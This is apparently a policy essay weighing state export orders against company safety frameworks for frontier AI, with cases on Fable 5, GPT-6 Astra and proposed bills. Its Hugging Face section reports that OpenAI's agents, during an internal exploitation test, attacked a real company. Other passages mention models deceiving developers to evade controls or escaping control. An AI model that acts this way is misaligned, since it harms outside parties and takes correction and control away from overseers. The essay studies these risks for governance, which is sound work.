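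AI companies accept part of the case for state control. Days before the order, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should have the power to "block or deter" the release of a model that third-party assessors found unacceptably risky. Anthropic repeated the point on the night it took Fable 5 offline, but said the process must be statutory, transparent and based on technical facts. OpenAI says no single company should decide how fast AI advances, but its blueprint would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, only recommend changes to a model. The developer would still decide whether to release it.

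One good reason to give the government's view weight is that officials have information that companies lack. OpenAI lists classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in weapons of mass destruction among the government's advantages. A developer might reasonably call a jailbreak minor without knowing that a foreign agency is already using it against a power company. Gottheimer says outside testers can't fill this gap because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

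The other reason is that companies have an interest in passing their own tests. Anthropic writes in its framework that "self-assessment is not enough". Reddie similarly argues that companies that have become gatekeepers for strategically important technology know more than officials do, but that their commercial incentives don't necessarily match the public's interests.

Both arguments support an outside check on the company's work, and the government is well placed to do one. They don't establish that any particular government decision came from such a check. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, writes that the June order lacked a published threshold, a technical finding, a way to contest its scope and an independent review.

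Officials can also make secret decisions for reasons other than safety. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* considers it understandable to worry, after the public clash over military use of Claude, that officials might use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies. A federal judge in California later found that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for public criticism and not because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

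Courts have disagreed about the designation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. The designation also came from the Pentagon rather than Commerce, so the finding of retaliation doesn't prove that Commerce acted for the same reason. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that a national-security decision must rest on a national-security judgement.

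Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found it "baffling" for the government to loosen controls on chip sales to China while cutting off even close allies from Anthropic's models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

Judging safety policies by state controls could also penalize developers for being honest about their models' risks. The forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* argues that Anthropic invited government scrutiny by loudly flagging its model's cyber abilities, and that the government then singled it out. Amazon's report set off the order, not Anthropic's warnings. But officials justified treating Anthropic differently by saying that other companies' models did not surpass Mythos, which Anthropic had advertised as the best at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.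 Another developer might conclude that it should describe its next model more modestly or test it less thoroughly.

Defenders of state decisions can reply that these are faults of one procedure. Officials could show classified evidence to a judge or a cleared evaluator and publish a summary, and a law could protect companies that report dangerous abilities. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. If a decision deserves trust only when somebody independent has checked the evidence, then the company's policy should be judged by that evidence, because an export restriction by itself shows only that the government wanted to restrict access.

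Anthropic also denies that government approval would prove a policy adequate. Under its framework, complying with federal law would give a developer neither immunity nor a presumption in its favour in lawsuits under other state laws.

### The June order

An explanation of how Anthropic complied with export law would not have helped anyone predict the June order, because BIS's published advice suggested that hosted use was not an export. But if the explanation had led Anthropic to prepare citizenship checks, some Americans might have kept access.

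Anthropic could not have matched the state's threshold, because Commerce had not published one. Anthropic had no cyber tier either. If both had been using something like Anthropic's draft severity scale, they would at least both have been arguing about how much Amazon's technique added to existing tools.

Commerce's decisions are understandable as judgements about who should have access, but they are a poor way to grade a safety policy. If they were the test, Fable 5's safeguards would have passed on 11 June, failed on 12 June and passed again on 30 June, although the main technical change was a classifier aimed at one technique. On 26 June, Mythos 5 would have passed for more than 100 organisations while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, still failed.

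The order had one benefit, since Anthropic closed the reported gap while the order was in force. That benefit must be weighed against what defenders lost. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after using the earlier Mythos Preview to find them. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, also concludes that an order meant to stop attackers hurt defenders.

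### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical tier for cybersecurity and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. As far as is publicly known, the state took no action.

An account of export compliance might have shown whether any of those testers were foreign, but it would not have given OpenAI a reason to withhold the abilities from an American. The government's cyber threshold might have given OpenAI such a reason. Because that threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell whether Astra crossed it or whether it is stricter than OpenAI's.

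The government made no public decision about the first model that OpenAI considered critically dangerous in cybersecurity, so judging OpenAI's restrictions by state decisions gives an odd result. If the lack of a decision counts as approval, the restrictions were unnecessary. Otherwise, this test can't be used to judge them.

OpenAI's own tier therefore covered a danger that no known state control did. But OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the time, and nobody outside the company could confirm that the safeguards were adequate for that tier. An independent evaluator with access to the model could have checked the safeguards without taking the decision away from OpenAI.

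### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face is the hardest case for both kinds of control. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that the breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt "advanced exploitation". OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, and they attacked a real company. The model was unreleased, so it had no foreign or American customers.

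Export compliance would have made no difference. OpenAI may have needed licences for foreign employees who could inspect the weights, but an entirely American team could have run the same test with the same result. The government's review framework would probably not have helped either, since it asks developers to submit models shortly before release. For the same reason, there was no state decision against which to judge OpenAI's policy.

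OpenAI's framework should have caught the problem, since it requires safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model at the High cyber tier. But OpenAI had underestimated this model, and the test was partly meant to find out what it could do. People running a dangerous test therefore need to assume the model may do better than expected.

Several proposed laws would not cover such a case. Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test of a model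 that OpenAI had not released.

The companies' own proposals have similar gaps. OpenAI's blueprint would require reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models". Anthropic's framework covers theft of a model's weights, malicious tampering with them, catastrophic harm, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach would probably count only under the deception provision, and only if the agents had deceived OpenAI.

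Periodic inspection of internal work would have had a better chance of finding the gap before the agents did. An assessor could have asked who was watching OpenAI's cyber tests and what would happen if an agent got out. OpenAI proposes that certified assessors regularly examine companies' most capable internal systems and how the companies monitor them. Anthropic would require companies to publish a risk report every six months, covering any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell.

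### Four ways to combine the two systems

| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal floor with company tiers above it | Legislators set the minimum; each company decides on anything stricter | The company's tests, which outside evaluators check | Companies do only the minimum, or weaken their own tiers when a rival gets ahead |
| Shared published thresholds | Developers and government testers agree on them; each developer applies them | Common tests and severity scales | The thresholds become outdated, or companies train models to pass |
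| A safe harbour for models that pass government tests | Government testers | Results for the version the company submitted | Someone bypasses the safeguards of an approved model, and the victims can't sue |
| A statutory licence with appeal | An agency, then a court | Written findings that somebody independent has checked | The agency favours some companies, or a dangerous model goes out while officials wait for a ruling |

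A legal floor would have left OpenAI free to restrict Astra more than the law required. Anthropic's framework shows how compliance checks might work. Each company would certify every year that it had followed its own policy. An evaluator with no financial interest in the company would have access to the unredacted risk report and the strongest models, and would publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

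Congress is divided over whether federal law should also be a minimum that states can exceed. Lieu would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is reworking the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

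The order in which Congress acts also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, warns that Congress could remove state laws quickly, while the tests and trained assessors that would replace them take years to develop. Until those were ready, there would be no working minimum standard.

Shared thresholds would have done most to clarify the June dispute. Anthropic presents its severity scale as a way for developers and governments to describe a jailbreak's risk in the same terms. Officials could publish such a threshold without publishing the test questions. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology, there are still no agreed methods for measuring a model's cyber or weapons capabilities, let alone the risk that it escapes control. The institute also notes that four years after Congress passed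 a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks on infrastructure, officials still hadn't settled which attacks they must report. A shared scale also wouldn't provide an independent check if each company scored its own jailbreaks.

A safe harbour would encourage companies to submit their models, but OpenAI and Anthropic both reject a general one. OpenAI says liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms. That seems right, since a government test covers one version of a model at one time, and somebody may find a new jailbreak the following week.

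A narrower safe harbour would be easier to defend. Officials could promise not to restrict a model that had passed the government's tests unless new evidence emerged, and victims would still be free to sue. This would reduce the penalty for disclosing a dangerous ability. Amazon's report might have counted as new evidence in June, but the government would have had to say what was new about it.

Any policy that relies on government testing needs enough testers. OpenAI's proposal would let a company release its model if CAISI missed a legal deadline, and Gottheimer's bill has a similar rule. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the agency's capacity limits how strong such a review can be. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and the agency can test one model at a time for 30 days. It could finish 12 of the 20 reviews, and the other eight models would be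 released untested. If every review ran for the extra 30 days that Gottheimer's bill allows, the agency would finish only six.

Rasser (2026) says in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that CAISI has roughly 30 staff, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. That is much less than the cost of shutting down a popular model.

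Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, makes the most detailed case for a statutory agency with a right of appeal. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then impose a temporary order and would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. The government would carry the burden of proof, and courts could review the result.

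The agency could also fit the remedy to the problem. A narrow jailbreak might require a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards might lead to restricted access. Under this system, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online over the weekend of 13 June while officials checked Amazon's report. If they had confirmed a serious danger, a temporary order could have lasted until mid-July, longer than the real one. Rasser's design therefore doesn't guarantee shorter shutdowns, but the company and its customers would learn why one had happened and how to challenge it.

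Critics worry that the industry would capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the June order already came from a private company's unverified report to senior officials, and that an agency with fixed terms, public funding and written findings would carry "strictly less" risk. He is right about June, but "strictly" is too strong, because an agency that licenses the same five companies for years has more opportunities to become dependent on them than an official who receives a single report.

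Anthropic has proposed a much narrower blocking power. It confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model foreseeably threatened, in the near term, to kill or badly injure over 50 people or to cause losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

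This would protect developers well against a repeat of June, which is presumably part of its appeal to Anthropic. It might protect the public less well, because the threshold depends on a prediction of harm, which is harder to establish than a test score. If a model created a 1% chance of a cyberattack costing $50 billion, the expected damage would be $500 million, which is below the limit, but the damage from the attack itself would be 50 times the limit. A judge would have to decide which figure to use and whether a 1% chance counts as near-term.

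The draft also appears weaker than Anthropic's June framework, which included an option to block new models from a company that had skipped an independent evaluation. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would let companies pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who want to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

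The best arrangement would probably combine minimum legal requirements, including inspection of internal testing, with a power like Rasser's to block models. The requirements would cover cases like Hugging Face, which a release licence would miss. The blocking power would give officials a better tool than an export order when a company wrongly insists that its model is safe. Companies would keep their own tiers for dangers that the law does not yet recognise, as OpenAI did with Astra.

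Congress may eventually pass some version of this. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that Senate negotiators want to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In the meantime, Commerce can send another developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.
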